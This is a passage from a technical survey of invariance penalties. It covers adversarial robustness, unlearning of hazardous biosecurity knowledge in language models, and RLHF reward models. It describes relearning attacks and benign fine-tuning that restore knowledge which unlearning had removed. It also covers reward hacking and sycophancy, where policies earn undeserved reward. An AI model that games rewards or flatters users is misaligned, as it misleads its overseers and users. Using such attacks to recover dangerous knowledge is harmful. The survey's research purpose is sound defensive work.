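In the first row, one source contained clean Wikipedia articles and the other contained articles with their HTML code. The method should ignore the code because its patterns do not carry over to clean text. Most of the improvement appears only with the special update rule, but with RoBERTa, separate heads alone lowered perplexity from 3.93 to 3.74, and the full method lowered it to 3.66.

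For the second row, Peyrard and colleagues swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she" in one source and left the other, which was four times as large, unchanged. The bias measure is zero when the model gives the male and female words equal probability and one when it gives all the probability to either. Here the averaged heads account for most of the reduction in bias. With RoBERTa they account for nearly all of it, as the bias fell from 0.317 to 0.291 with averaged heads and to 0.290 with the full method.

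Balance between the sources may explain much of this result. Drawing batches from each source in turn gives the small source as much weight as the large one, while ordinary training lets the large source dominate. When the two sources were equally large, ordinary training reached a bias of 0.308, almost the same as the invariant method with unequal sources. An ordinary model trained on equal numbers of batches from each source would have been an informative control. The remaining bias is also considerable, since a value of 0.309 in a single sentence corresponds to odds of more than four to one for one gender, although the averages include runs of only 10 steps. The reduction in bias did not measurably worsen perplexity, which was 5.82 for both methods with DistilBERT.

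The last two rows come from the Pile, a collection of 20 kinds of text, 11 of which were used for training. Perplexity fell by 22% on the training domains and by 4% on new ones. If the method worked by discarding features that hold only in some domains, it should help most on new domains and might do worse on the training domains. Better optimisation or a better balance between domains would fit these results more naturally. Across all the experiments, Peyrard and colleagues estimate a 63% chance, give or take 10 points, that their method beats averaged heads under matched settings.

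They also tried English and Farsi as environments, and perplexity fell from 14.56 to 6.44. They suggest that the shared body may recognise the language and process each one separately. If so, this is the loophole that exists whenever environments do not overlap.

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, proposes testing for invariance when a language model is in use. The essay describes the evidence for IRM over ERM as limited, partly because a single label carries only a few bits of information about the mechanism behind it. Lopez-Paz argues that a model should judge a statement by whether it holds across independent sources, since frequent repetition can make a falsehood probable. If a training corpus repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model will assign this a high probability, although newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers all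 contradict it. The environments are again sources of information, and they must be independent because copies of the same false report agree with one another.

### Training on perturbed images

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Adversarial training* is the standard defence. At each step, it searches within a fixed limit for the alteration δ that most increases the model's loss, and then trains the model on the altered input:

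minimise E[max ℓ(f(X + δ), Y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε] over f.

Attacks differ in their measure of an alteration's size, such as the largest change to any pixel or the total change over all pixels. They also differ in strength and in the quantity they optimise. Training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against another.

In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) treat each type of attack as an environment and unaltered images as another. They minimise the classifier's average loss over these environments plus β times the variance of the losses, which is the V-REx penalty. They want the model to be about equally robust to every attack seen in training, and hope this will extend to new attacks.

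These environments are unusual because they change throughout training, as each attack searches for the current model's weaknesses. To check that the attacks produce different distributions, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of nine attacks had produced an alteration. It was right 45% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. This shows the inputs differ between attacks, but not that any feature's link to the label changes, as a spurious feature's would.

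A zero penalty guarantees only that the average loss is the same for every attack used in training. A model that assigned equal probability to all ten classes would have zero penalty, with a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, on every input. A zero penalty also does not guarantee a similar loss under attacks not used in training.

Equal losses are also a questionable target here, because strong attacks produce harder examples than weak ones. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) examines cases in which one environment has harder examples than another. A truly invariant predictor then has unequal losses, and V-REx fails to find it. The paper instead compares weighted losses, and V-REx is the special case in which the weights are uniform. In Ibrahim and colleagues' setting, the same images with the same labels appear under every attack, so the examples differ across attacks in difficulty but not in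 label noise.

The penalty's gradient shows who pays for the equality. With m environments, losses R_e and mean loss R̄, the gradient of R_e enters each update with weight

(1 + 2β·(R_e − R̄))/m.

This weight is negative if R_e is more than 1/(2β) below the mean. Ibrahim and colleagues usually set β to 10, so the threshold is 0.05. Suppose the loss is 0.3 on unaltered images and 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 under three attacks. The weights are then −2.25, −1.25, 0.75 and 3.75, so an update pushes up the loss on unaltered images. In their experiments, they introduced the penalty only after ordinary training on the attacks had levelled off, and they stopped training when robustness to the known attacks peaked.

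### Robustness gained and clean accuracy lost

The experiments use MNIST, with uncoloured digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The combined score counts a prediction as correct only if it stays correct under every attack in the evaluation, including types and strengths not used in training. The score omits one attack on each dataset that defeated nearly all the models.

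| Dataset and training method | Unaltered images | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average over attacks | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| MNIST, the same with V-REx | 90.0% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR10, average over attacks | 80.0% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR10, the same with V-REx | 76.8% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR10, composite attack | 78.6% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR10, composite attack, then V-REx | 77.4% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR10, one attack type | 80.8% | 16.9% |

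The penalty improved worst-case accuracy in every comparison. On MNIST, the gain came from attacks outside the training set, since combined accuracy against the known attacks hardly changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%. On CIFAR10, accuracy against the known attacks roughly doubled, from 14.5% to 29.2%. The penalty also lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points on unaltered digits and 3.2 points on unaltered photographs. Ibrahim and colleagues call this loss slight, which fits the photographs better than the digits, where the error rate rose from 1% to 10%.

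The first two pairs of rows are good controls. Both methods in each pair train on the same attacks, so the gain came from the penalty rather than from a wider choice of attacks. Longer training does not explain the gain either, because on MNIST both versions stopped after 1,125 passes through the data, and on CIFAR10 the version with the penalty stopped earlier, after 110 passes instead of 140. The tables do not report the spread over repeated runs, but the gains are large.

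The pair with the composite attack is less informative. This baseline combines three attacks by choosing the most damaging one at each step of the search, which leaves only one environment and no variance to penalise. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore replaced the composite attack with its three components when they added the penalty. When they kept the composite attack for the main loss and added only the variance of the components' losses, they saw no benefit. In preliminary tests, the penalty also did not help a model previously trained on a single attack type.

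Even the good controls do not show why the penalty improves results. It shifts weight from easy attacks to hard ones, and a simpler way of emphasising hard attacks might work equally well. Ibrahim and colleagues leave out a baseline that trains on the most damaging attack for each image, because earlier work had found it weaker than the composite attack. They name distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on the worst-performing group, and IRM as methods for future study. Comparing the penalty with distributionally robust optimisation would show whether equalising the losses has any benefit beyond that of emphasising the largest one.

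Some evidence suggests that the benefit extends beyond attacks that limit the size of pixel changes. On CIFAR10, the penalty raised accuracy from 24.5% to 63.5% against an attack that shifts colours, and from 4.0% to 31.8% against one that distorts shapes. Training on one attack type reached only 50.5% and 12.1%. For ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and noise, the penalty raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 48.2%, but training on one attack type without any penalty reached 52.3%.

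### Adversarial training as a way to invariance

Xin, Wang and colleagues instead use perturbations to remove spurious features. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proposes domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), which searches for one perturbation δ_e per environment and adds it to every image in that environment, while the model learns to lower the resulting loss. The environments are the usual ones, such as photographs and sketches, and the goal is accuracy on unaltered images from new sources.

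For small perturbations, the DAT objective is approximately

Σ [R_e + ε·‖E_e[∇ₓℓ]‖],

where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to its pixels. IRMv1 turns out to contain the same gradient. In a network with piecewise linear activations and no bias terms, multiplying all the pixels of an image by a number close to 1 multiplies the output by the same number. The derivative that IRMv1 squares is therefore E_e[∇ₓℓ·x], the average product of each image with its own gradient. Bias terms add a correction. DAT makes the model insensitive to adding one pattern to every image in an environment, and IRMv1 makes it insensitive to brightening or darkening them all by the same factor.

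Xin and colleagues therefore describe the IRMv1 penalty as the square of a reweighted DAT penalty. If each environment contains a single image and the perturbation is proportional to that image, the squared change in loss under DAT equals the IRMv1 penalty up to a constant factor and the bias terms. But the reweighting matters a great deal in larger environments, as the three-variable example shows. All its variables have mean zero, so for a linear rule with weights v and half the squared error as the loss, shifting every input by δ adds exactly (v·δ)²/2 to the risk. The worst shift adds ε²‖v‖²/2 in both environments. This is an ordinary penalty on large weights, and it is the same for the stable rule, Ŷ = X₁, as for Ŷ = X₂. Unlike IRMv1, DAT does not distinguish between these rules, so robustness to a shared shift is a different guarantee from a zero IRMv1 penalty.

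For photographs, Xin and colleagues argue separately that a single pattern added to all pictures taken on grass will mostly affect the background, because the pictures share a smooth green background while the animals in them vary. The argument relies on an assumption about how spurious features look, which IRM does not make. The researchers tested the argument on 4,185 images whose objects had been pasted onto random backgrounds. DAT reached 72.6% accuracy and ERM 71.9%, a difference about as large as the sampling error of either figure.

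The main comparison covers four datasets. Two of them, the coloured digits and NICO (objects photographed in different contexts), contain correlations that change between environments. The other two are PACS and the wildlife pictures of Beery and colleagues.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.4% |
| NICO | 72.1% | 73.3% | 72.6% |
| PACS | 81.5% | 81.1% | 82.0% |
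| Wildlife | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.7% |

DAT beat ERM on all four datasets, but by half a point or less on all except the coloured digits. On NICO, the uncertainty is more than 1.5 points, which is larger than DAT's lead. In Xin and colleagues' own runs on PACS, DAT was more accurate than ERM by 3.4 points on cartoons and 4.7 on sketches, but less accurate by 2.1 points on photographs.

The large gain on the coloured digits depends on choosing the final network with data from the test environment. When networks were selected with validation data from the training environments only, DAT averaged 52.1% and ERM 52.0%, and both scored about 10% in the reversed environment. When they were selected with test data, DAT reached 47.5% in the reversed environment and ERM 30.0%, so DAT still did no better than guessing. DAT scored 78.5% and 79.3% in the other two test environments, more than the 75% achievable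 from the digit alone, so the selected networks probably still used colour, and part of DAT's high average comes from using this spurious feature where it helped.

A control with one perturbation for all environments together reached 29.0% in the reversed environment under the same selection rule, about the same as ERM, so using a separate perturbation for each environment does make a difference. The theoretical link to IRMv1 can hardly explain this difference, because the approximation requires small perturbations. The search on the coloured digits allowed perturbations of length up to 100, while two such images can differ by at most about 40.

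## The penalty in machine unlearning for language models

*Unlearning* trains a finished language model to lose specified knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while keeping its other abilities. After someone fine-tunes the model on an unrelated task, it can often answer the old questions again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, try to prevent this by adding the IRMv1 penalty to the unlearning objective. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who worked on total variation.) Their method, *invariant LLM unlearning* (ILU), made unlearning much more durable in most of their tests, but it is doubtful that invariance explains the gain.

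### Forget loss and retain loss

Retraining a large model without the unwanted data would cost too much, so most methods continue to train the existing model on

minimise ℓ_f(θ) + γ·ℓ_r(θ) over θ,

where θ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss ℓ_f is computed on a *forget set* of texts that contain the unwanted knowledge, and minimising it disrupts the model there. The retain loss ℓ_r keeps the model's behaviour on other texts intact, and γ sets the balance.

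The simplest forget loss is the usual training loss with its sign reversed. It has no lower limit, so training can go on making the forget texts less likely until the whole model breaks down. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) instead treats the forget texts as answers that a user has rejected. Let r be the probability that the model assigns to a text, divided by the probability it assigned before unlearning. The forget loss is the average of

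(2/β)·log(1 + r^β),

which cannot fall below zero. Compared with the simple method, each text's gradient has the weight 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This weight is 1 at the start. With β = 0.1, it is about 0.02 once r has fallen to 10⁻²⁰, and a passage of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) reaches that point when each token is only about 9% less likely than before. NPO thus eases off as the model moves away from the text.

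*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) pulls the activations at one early layer towards a fixed random vector on forget texts, so that later layers receive little usable information. On other texts, it keeps that layer's activations close to those of the original model. Both losses are squared distances. Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, object that RMU's inventors chose the layer by trial and error rather than from theory.

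A common test is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. *Forget quality* is one minus the model's accuracy on such questions. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random has a forget quality of 0.75 on average.

### How fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Wang and colleagues unlearned biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-weight model, and then fine-tuned it separately on six ordinary tasks: school maths problems (GSM8K), news topics (AGNews), the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), common-sense pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande), logical entailment (MNLI) and paraphrases (QQP). The unlearning method RMU had raised forget quality from 0.36 to 0.68, but forget quality averaged only 0.42 during fine-tuning. None of the six tasks teaches biosecurity, so the knowledge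 must have survived in the weights.

The problem also occurs in image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made classifiers unlearn individual examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten examples, raised it back to nearly 100%.

Recovery also depends on what the new data have in common with the forgotten data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes it more to shared sentence structure than to shared topic. In one of the paper's findings, from a test about fictional authors, fine-tuning on similarly structured questions about other authors restored names that the model had stopped producing, as Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Change Is Damage*.

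### Adding the penalty

ILU treats each fine-tuning dataset as an environment and solves

minimise ℓ_f(θ) + γ·ℓ_r(θ) + λ·Σ (∂ℓ_i(w·θ)/∂w at w = 1)² over θ.

Here ℓ_i is the model's prediction loss on dataset i, and w is the dummy multiplier from IRMv1. The default version uses a single dataset, GSM8K. Wang and colleagues hope that a model trained this way will also keep its unlearning when someone later fine-tunes it on other data. The obvious alternative, simulating fine-tuning during unlearning and training against the result, takes far more computation.

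The next table gives the WMDP results for Zephyr-7B. The third column averages forget quality over the six tasks and over three points in each fine-tuning run: a quarter of the way through, halfway and at the end. The MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, are from before fine-tuning.

| Method | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Forget quality during fine-tuning | MMLU | Accuracy on the new tasks |
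|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.36 | 0.37 | 58.2% | 82.5% |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 57.5% | 82.4% |
| RMU with ILU, GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.65 | 57.6% | 82.3% |
| RMU with ILU, three datasets | 0.67 | 0.64 | 57.4% | 81.9% |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 56.7% | 80.3% |
| NPO with ILU, GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.56 | 55.5% | 81.2% |
| NPO with ILU, three datasets | 0.53 | 0.52 | 51.7% | 81.0% |

With RMU, the penalty removed almost all of the decline and barely reduced general knowledge or accuracy on the new tasks. The gain extends to tasks not used in the penalty, since the average without GSM8K is also 0.65, compared with 0.42 for plain RMU. With NPO, the gain is smaller, and nearly half of it was present before any fine-tuning.

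### Copyrighted text and deliberate attacks

Wang and colleagues also tested ILU with NPO on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text that covers BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures how much of the text a model reproduces word for word and how well it answers questions about the content, so lower scores mean better forgetting. The most striking result was on the news articles, where fine-tuning on WinoGrande raised the word-for-word score of the model trained with NPO alone from 2.5 to 57.3, almost the original model's 58.4, while the ILU model stayed at zero.

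Averages over all six fine-tuning tasks give a more mixed picture.

| Measure | Original model | NPO, before and after fine-tuning | NPO with ILU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, word for word | 58.4 | 2.5 and 29.4 | 0.0 and 0.4 |
| News, questions | 63.9 | 40.8 and 53.1 | 47.0 and 47.0 |
| Books, word for word | 99.8 | 0.0 and 5.6 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| Books, questions | 59.4 | 0.0 and 34.9 | 0.0 and 23.8 |

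ILU suppressed verbatim recall almost completely. Its score on questions about the news stayed stable, but the ILU model had forgotten less than the NPO model before fine-tuning. On questions about the books, fine-tuning restored much of the knowledge with either method. The ILU model had also lost more of the book knowledge it was meant to keep, scoring 45.2 before fine-tuning, compared with 57.2 for NPO.

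A harder test is a *relearning attack*, which fine-tunes the model on the forgotten material. Wang and colleagues used 60 examples from the forget set. Forget quality fell from 0.68 to 0.36 for RMU alone, which is no better than the original model, and from 0.68 to 0.54 for RMU with ILU. A rival method, *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), did better, with a fall from 0.66 to 0.60. The order was the same for NPO, which ended at 0.37 alone, 0.50 with ILU and 0.54 with SAM. Wang and colleagues argue that SAM builds in prior knowledge of the attack, whereas ILU uses only maths problems.

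They compared ILU with two other defences on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size, again over the six ordinary tasks. *Latent adversarial training* perturbs the model's activations during unlearning. *Tamper-resistant safeguards* (TAR) trains the model to withstand a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it. Average forget quality during fine-tuning was 0.61 for plain NPO, 0.64 for latent adversarial training, and 0.70 for both TAR and ILU. TAR took 7,442 minutes to train, about 63 times as long as ILU, which took 118. Plain NPO took 15 minutes.

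### A zero penalty and the forgotten knowledge

These results show that something in ILU makes unlearning more durable. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty keeps the model stationary under fine-tuning. This would be a natural explanation if the model were stationary in all its weights, because the gradient on GSM8K would then be zero and fine-tuning would leave the weights unchanged.

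The IRMv1 term is much weaker. It is zero when multiplying all the logits by a constant would not lower the loss on the maths problems, whatever the gradient with respect to the weights. This assumes that the released code applies w to the logits, as the formula implies. The experiments fit this weaker reading, since both RMU versions could still learn from GSM8K and reached about 42% on it.

The condition demands little. Multiplying any unlearned model's output layer by the number that minimises its loss on GSM8K brings the penalty to zero. This rescaling does not change how the model ranks the options in a multiple-choice question, and it leaves every layer below the output unchanged. With RMU, even the forget and retain losses stay the same, since they depend only on an early layer. There is no reason to expect the rescaling to make the knowledge harder to recover.

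Training does not have to take this shortcut, and it cannot if it updates only the early layers. The penalty then has to act through the way those layers process maths problems, which might make the unlearning more durable as a side effect. But that durability would come from the path training took, and the invariance condition would not guarantee it.

Another difficulty is that ILU's penalty leaves out the forget loss. IRM computes its penalty from the same risks as its main objective, one for each environment. ILU's main objective trains the model to forget biosecurity knowledge, but its penalty uses the loss for predicting solutions to maths problems. A more faithful translation of IRM would treat each fine-tuned copy of the model as an environment and require the forget loss to stay low in every copy. TAR is closer to this than ILU is, though it does not use IRM.

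### One environment or three

When GSM8K is the only environment, there is no other to compare it with. Ordinary training on it already satisfies the condition, because at a minimum of the loss no multiplier other than 1 can reduce the loss further.

Several datasets should therefore work better than one, and Wang and colleagues tried GSM8K, AGNews and WinoGrande together. The table shows forget quality during fine-tuning on each task, with RMU as the base method.

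| Fine-tuning task | RMU | ILU, GSM8K only | ILU, three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AGNews | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| WinoGrande | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| SST-2 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| MNLI | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| QQP | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The three-dataset version included AGNews and WinoGrande in its penalty, but did worse on both than the version whose penalty used only GSM8K, a maths dataset. It also did slightly better on the three tasks outside its penalty than on the three inside. The GSM8K version had no special protection against fine-tuning on GSM8K. If the penalty protected the model specifically against the kinds of fine-tuning it included, each version should have done better on the datasets in its penalty. The differences are small and the table gives no spread over repeated runs, so I would not read much into their direction, but the results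 show no advantage for the datasets in the penalty.

Wang and colleagues suggest that more datasets complicate the optimisation because unlearning has to agree with several fine-tuning directions at once. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since the single dataset had batches of 48 examples and each of the three had only 16. Squaring a derivative estimated from a small batch overstates its square by the variance of the noise, so noise may have made up more of the three-dataset penalty. Even so, the results show no sign of the benefit that the IRM rationale predicts from extra environments.

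### The missing control

If ordinary training on GSM8K also drives the penalty towards zero, the natural control is to add GSM8K to the retain loss and omit the penalty. Wang and colleagues do not report such a run. Their retain set is WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, so ILU differs from its baselines in the training data as well as in the penalty. ILU also trains for nearly eight times as long as NPO on LLaMA-3, and no baseline has the same training time.

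Existing evidence on what the control might find is mixed. Tian and Zhou fine-tuned unlearned Zephyr-7B models on WikiText, which was also part of the retain set. RMU's forget quality fell only from 70.1% after 10 samples to 68.5% after 500. This fits the idea that fine-tuning does less harm when its data were in the retain loss, although 500 samples is a mild attack. NPO's forget quality fell from 58.2% to 39.8% in the same test, so any such protection does not extend to every method. Siddiqui and colleagues found that fine-tuning image classifiers on the retain set itself restored performance on the forgotten examples, which also counts against the idea.

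An explanation based on the retain loss would also have to account for the transfer to other tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the GSM8K penalty protected RMU against fine-tuning on AGNews, but WikiText in the retain set did not. Perhaps question-answer pairs resemble later fine-tuning data more than encyclopedia prose does, which would agree with the finding about sentence structure. A run with GSM8K in the retain loss would settle this and take little compute.

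One ILU variant comes close to a control for the effect of extra data, because it applies the penalty to the forget set, which is already part of the unlearning loss. This version was also more durable than plain RMU when fine-tuned on AGNews, though less so than the GSM8K version, so some of the gain seems not to depend on extra data. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a conflict with unlearning, since meeting the penalty's condition on the forget set may require better predictions there. But a model that gives every token the same logit also meets the condition, even though its predictions are no better than chance.

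The choice of the penalty weight, λ, is also unclear. According to the paper's appendix, the search covered values from 0.1 to 2.0. But according to the discussion of the sensitivity test, values above 0.1 may reduce forget quality, and 0.05 is too small to make the unlearning durable. Together, these statements leave a narrow useful range at the bottom of the search. The paper also does not report whether λ was chosen using forget quality after fine-tuning. If it was, the six tasks would not be a fully independent test.

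### Directions in weight space

Wang and colleagues support their explanation with *task vectors*, the differences between a model's weights before and after training. For NPO, the cosine between the unlearning vector and the vector of later fine-tuning is −0.41, an angle of about 114 degrees, so fine-tuning partly reverses the unlearning. For ILU, the cosine is 0.09, or about 85 degrees, so fine-tuning moves the weights almost at right angles to the unlearning and leaves it mostly in place.

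But ILU does worse than NPO on their second criterion. They count it against a method if fine-tuning moves the unlearned model in the same direction as it moves the original model. The cosine between the two directions is 0.36 for ILU and 0.16 for NPO.

Two unrelated directions in a space of seven billion dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so ILU's 85 degrees is what we would expect from two unrelated updates. NPO's figures are stranger. Its unlearning vector has a cosine of −0.92 with the vector for fine-tuning the original model, as if forgetting biosecurity were almost the exact opposite of learning an ordinary task. The angles describe how the two models differ after training, but they don't show whether the invariance term, the maths data or the longer training caused the difference.

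### Flat regions and other explanations

A rival explanation is that unlearning lasts when the model ends up in a flat region of the loss, where moderate changes to the weights have little effect. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) targets such regions directly. At each step it looks for the small change to the weights that would most damage the unlearning, then lowers the forget loss at that point. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAM and other ways of smoothing the loss consistently improve resistance to relearning.

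Wang and colleagues suggest that some of their models learn new tasks slightly better because ILU probably smooths the loss, but they do not measure smoothness. If they are right, smoothness could also account for the durability, and it would explain why the choice of dataset matters so little. Comparing ILU with SAM on the six ordinary tasks would help, but the paper compares them only under the relearning attack, where SAM does better.

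Optimising for flatness can make unlearning easier to reverse. Li and colleagues tested NPO with and without SAM on two benchmarks and two models, then retrained each unlearned model on part of the forget set. The models unlearned with SAM recovered more of the forgotten knowledge in all four settings. With 10% of the forget set, for example, the recovery score on one benchmark was 22.6 with SAM and 18.2 without. They attribute this to SAM preparing the model for one small change to the weights, while fine-tuning accumulates many steps.

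Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, leave the unlearning objective alone and change the optimiser. Several of them also worked on ILU. They estimate the gradient without computing any derivative, by drawing a random direction u of length one and forming

[(ℓ(θ + μu) − ℓ(θ − μu))/(2μ)]·u.

On average, this follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over random changes of size μ. The steps are noisy, so a hybrid version alternates them with steps of Adam, a standard optimiser that uses exact derivatives. The table shows results for NPO on the Harry Potter books, where the attack is 100 steps of fine-tuning on forgotten text. HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose the best of four endings to a story.

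| Optimiser | Questions about the books, before and after the attack | Retained knowledge, before and after | HellaSwag before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 59.4 and 36.8 | 66.9 and 50.5 | 50.0% |
| Adam | 0.0 and 34.8 | 53.7 and 51.0 | 31.0% |
| SAM | 0.0 and 22.5 | 35.2 and 46.0 | 29.7% |
| Derivative-free | 23.9 and 16.4 | 36.6 and 21.1 | 44.7% |
| Hybrid | 0.0 and 0.0 | 54.8 and 38.5 | 28.4% |

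The attack lowers even the original model's score to 36.8, so the model unlearned with Adam recovered nearly as much as it could, while the hybrid recovered nothing. Lang and colleagues also mixed the weights of models unlearned with Adam and with the derivative-free optimiser in varying proportions. The scores did not stay stable as the proportions changed, so the two models had settled in separate regions of the loss. This suggests that where a model settles in the loss matters, as well as how flat the surrounding region is.

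*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that the usual methods mostly change the dominant components of the model's internal representations, which fine-tuning easily restores, and leave the minor components almost untouched. Its own method targets the minor components. Tian and Zhou look for the attention heads most involved in the harmful knowledge and perturb them during unlearning. Their method kept forget quality at 66.7% after fine-tuning on 10 forget-set samples, compared with 51.6% for RMU, but it fell to 42.2% with 50 samples.

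None of these accounts needs environments or an invariant predictor. SAM and ILU have been compared directly, but only under the relearning attack. Lang and colleagues cite ILU but compare their optimisers with SAM instead. Tian and Zhou do not include ILU among their baselines, and Li and colleagues do not include it in their main comparison.

### Durable forgetting and the ability to learn

A model that hardly responds to fine-tuning will not relearn what it has forgotten, but it will not learn much else either. Li and colleagues argue that tests of durable unlearning often fail to distinguish this general resistance from resistance to relearning only the forgotten material. Their method, *update-matched unlearning*, first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forgotten answers and records the change in its weights, Δ. It then adds Δ to both the model being trained and a frozen copy of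 the unlearned model. With Δ added to both, the model being trained must still fail on the forgotten answers, and its predictions on other data must match those of the frozen copy.

The key comparison is with a version that matches the frozen copy *before* the change. The next table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about fictional authors. Recovery is the score on forgotten questions after retraining on a tenth of the forget set, and lower is better.

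| Method | Recovery | Accuracy after learning AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning alone | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Matching the copy before the change | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Matching the copy after the change | 25.0 | 85.2% |

The two defences look equally durable when judged by recovery alone, even though one made the model worse at learning and the other made it better. The hybrid optimiser may also seem durable because it impaired the model's ability to learn. The model unlearned with it scores close to the 25% expected from guessing on HellaSwag, and under attack it lost 16 points on the knowledge it was meant to retain, whereas the model unlearned with Adam lost fewer than three.

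On WMDP, the ILU models mostly learned the six new tasks about as well as the other models did. The one clear exception on the news benchmark came after fine-tuning on WinoGrande, when the ILU model reached 59.0% on that task and the NPO model reached 67.4%. After this same fine-tuning, the NPO model's word-for-word recall returned almost completely, while the ILU model's stayed at zero. Part of that difference in recall may be because the ILU model learned less.

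In the paper's sample outputs, the models are given the opening of an ordinary passage about the history of mRNA vaccines. The fine-tuned NPO and RMU models continue it fluently, while the fine-tuned ILU model produces a string of repeated fragments. ILU's unlearning has survived fine-tuning in the sense that the model still breaks down on biology, including harmless biology. At least some of the knowledge was still there, however, since 60 examples from the forget set were enough to lower the model's forget quality from 0.68 to 0.54.

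## The penalty in preference training and safety alignment

Developers use human preferences to shape how a language model answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model*, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, then learns to give the chosen answers higher scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the usual Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that y₁ beats y₂ to σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Training minimises the average of

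−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model, now called the *policy* π, learns to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where the policy itself writes the answers y, and the KL divergence measures how far it has moved from its starting point π_ref.

A reward model learns to use any feature that helps predict people's choices. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that longer answers got clearly higher scores. Annotators may also favour answers that agree with them, which teaches the model to reward *sycophancy*, agreement with the user whether or not the user is right. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes rewritings that keep the meaning of the answers but reverse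 the reward model's preference. RLHF makes such errors worse because it optimises the policy for high scores, so the policy learns to produce answers whose high scores are undeserved (*reward hacking*).

### What IRMv1 would do here

The preference loss is the logistic loss with the difference in reward as its logit, so IRMv1 would apply to it without change. The environments could be groups of annotators. Suppose that the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons in one group and 70% in another of equal size. A reward model that uses only which answer is longer will be overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, like the classifier that used only the backgrounds of cows and camels, so the penalty for relying on length would be positive. If both groups favoured longer answers equally often, the penalty would be zero and IRMv1 would treat length as an invariant feature.

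None of the methods below does this. Some compare average rewards between environments, as V-REx compares risks, and others pursue invariance by different means.

### Equal returns in inferred groups

An early attempt left the reward model alone and changed the reinforcement learning. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, start from the observation that a policy tends to improve on easy prompts and neglect hard ones. They divide its answers into two groups and

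maximise E[return] − λ·Var(R_1, R_2),

where the return is the total reward for an answer and R_1 and R_2 are the average returns of the groups. This is the V-REx penalty with returns in place of risks. Nobody labels the groups. A classifier attached to the critic, the network that estimates returns during training, assigns each answer to a group and learns to make the variance as large as possible, while the policy learns to make it small. The idea resembles the environment inference of EIIL, but here the division changes throughout training.

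A classifier that can predict returns will put low-return answers in one group and high-return answers in the other. The penalty then measures the spread of returns, which may be unrelated to any unstable feature. The returns also come from the reward model, so a policy that earns undeserved reward for long answers equally in both groups has zero penalty. Zheng and colleagues report more stable training and better results than PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for a general assistant and for summarisation. Their method also lets the policy move further from π_ref on the harder group, so a comparison with PPO does not show the effect of the variance penalty alone.

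### Causal reward models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, specify a spurious feature Z in advance, such as answer length. They want *counterfactual invariance*, meaning that the reward would stay the same if only Z changed. Testing this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in Z, so they instead require the reward to be statistically independent of Z, a weaker condition that counterfactual invariance implies under their causal assumptions. They sort the answers into bins by Z and penalise the *maximum mean discrepancy* between bins, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

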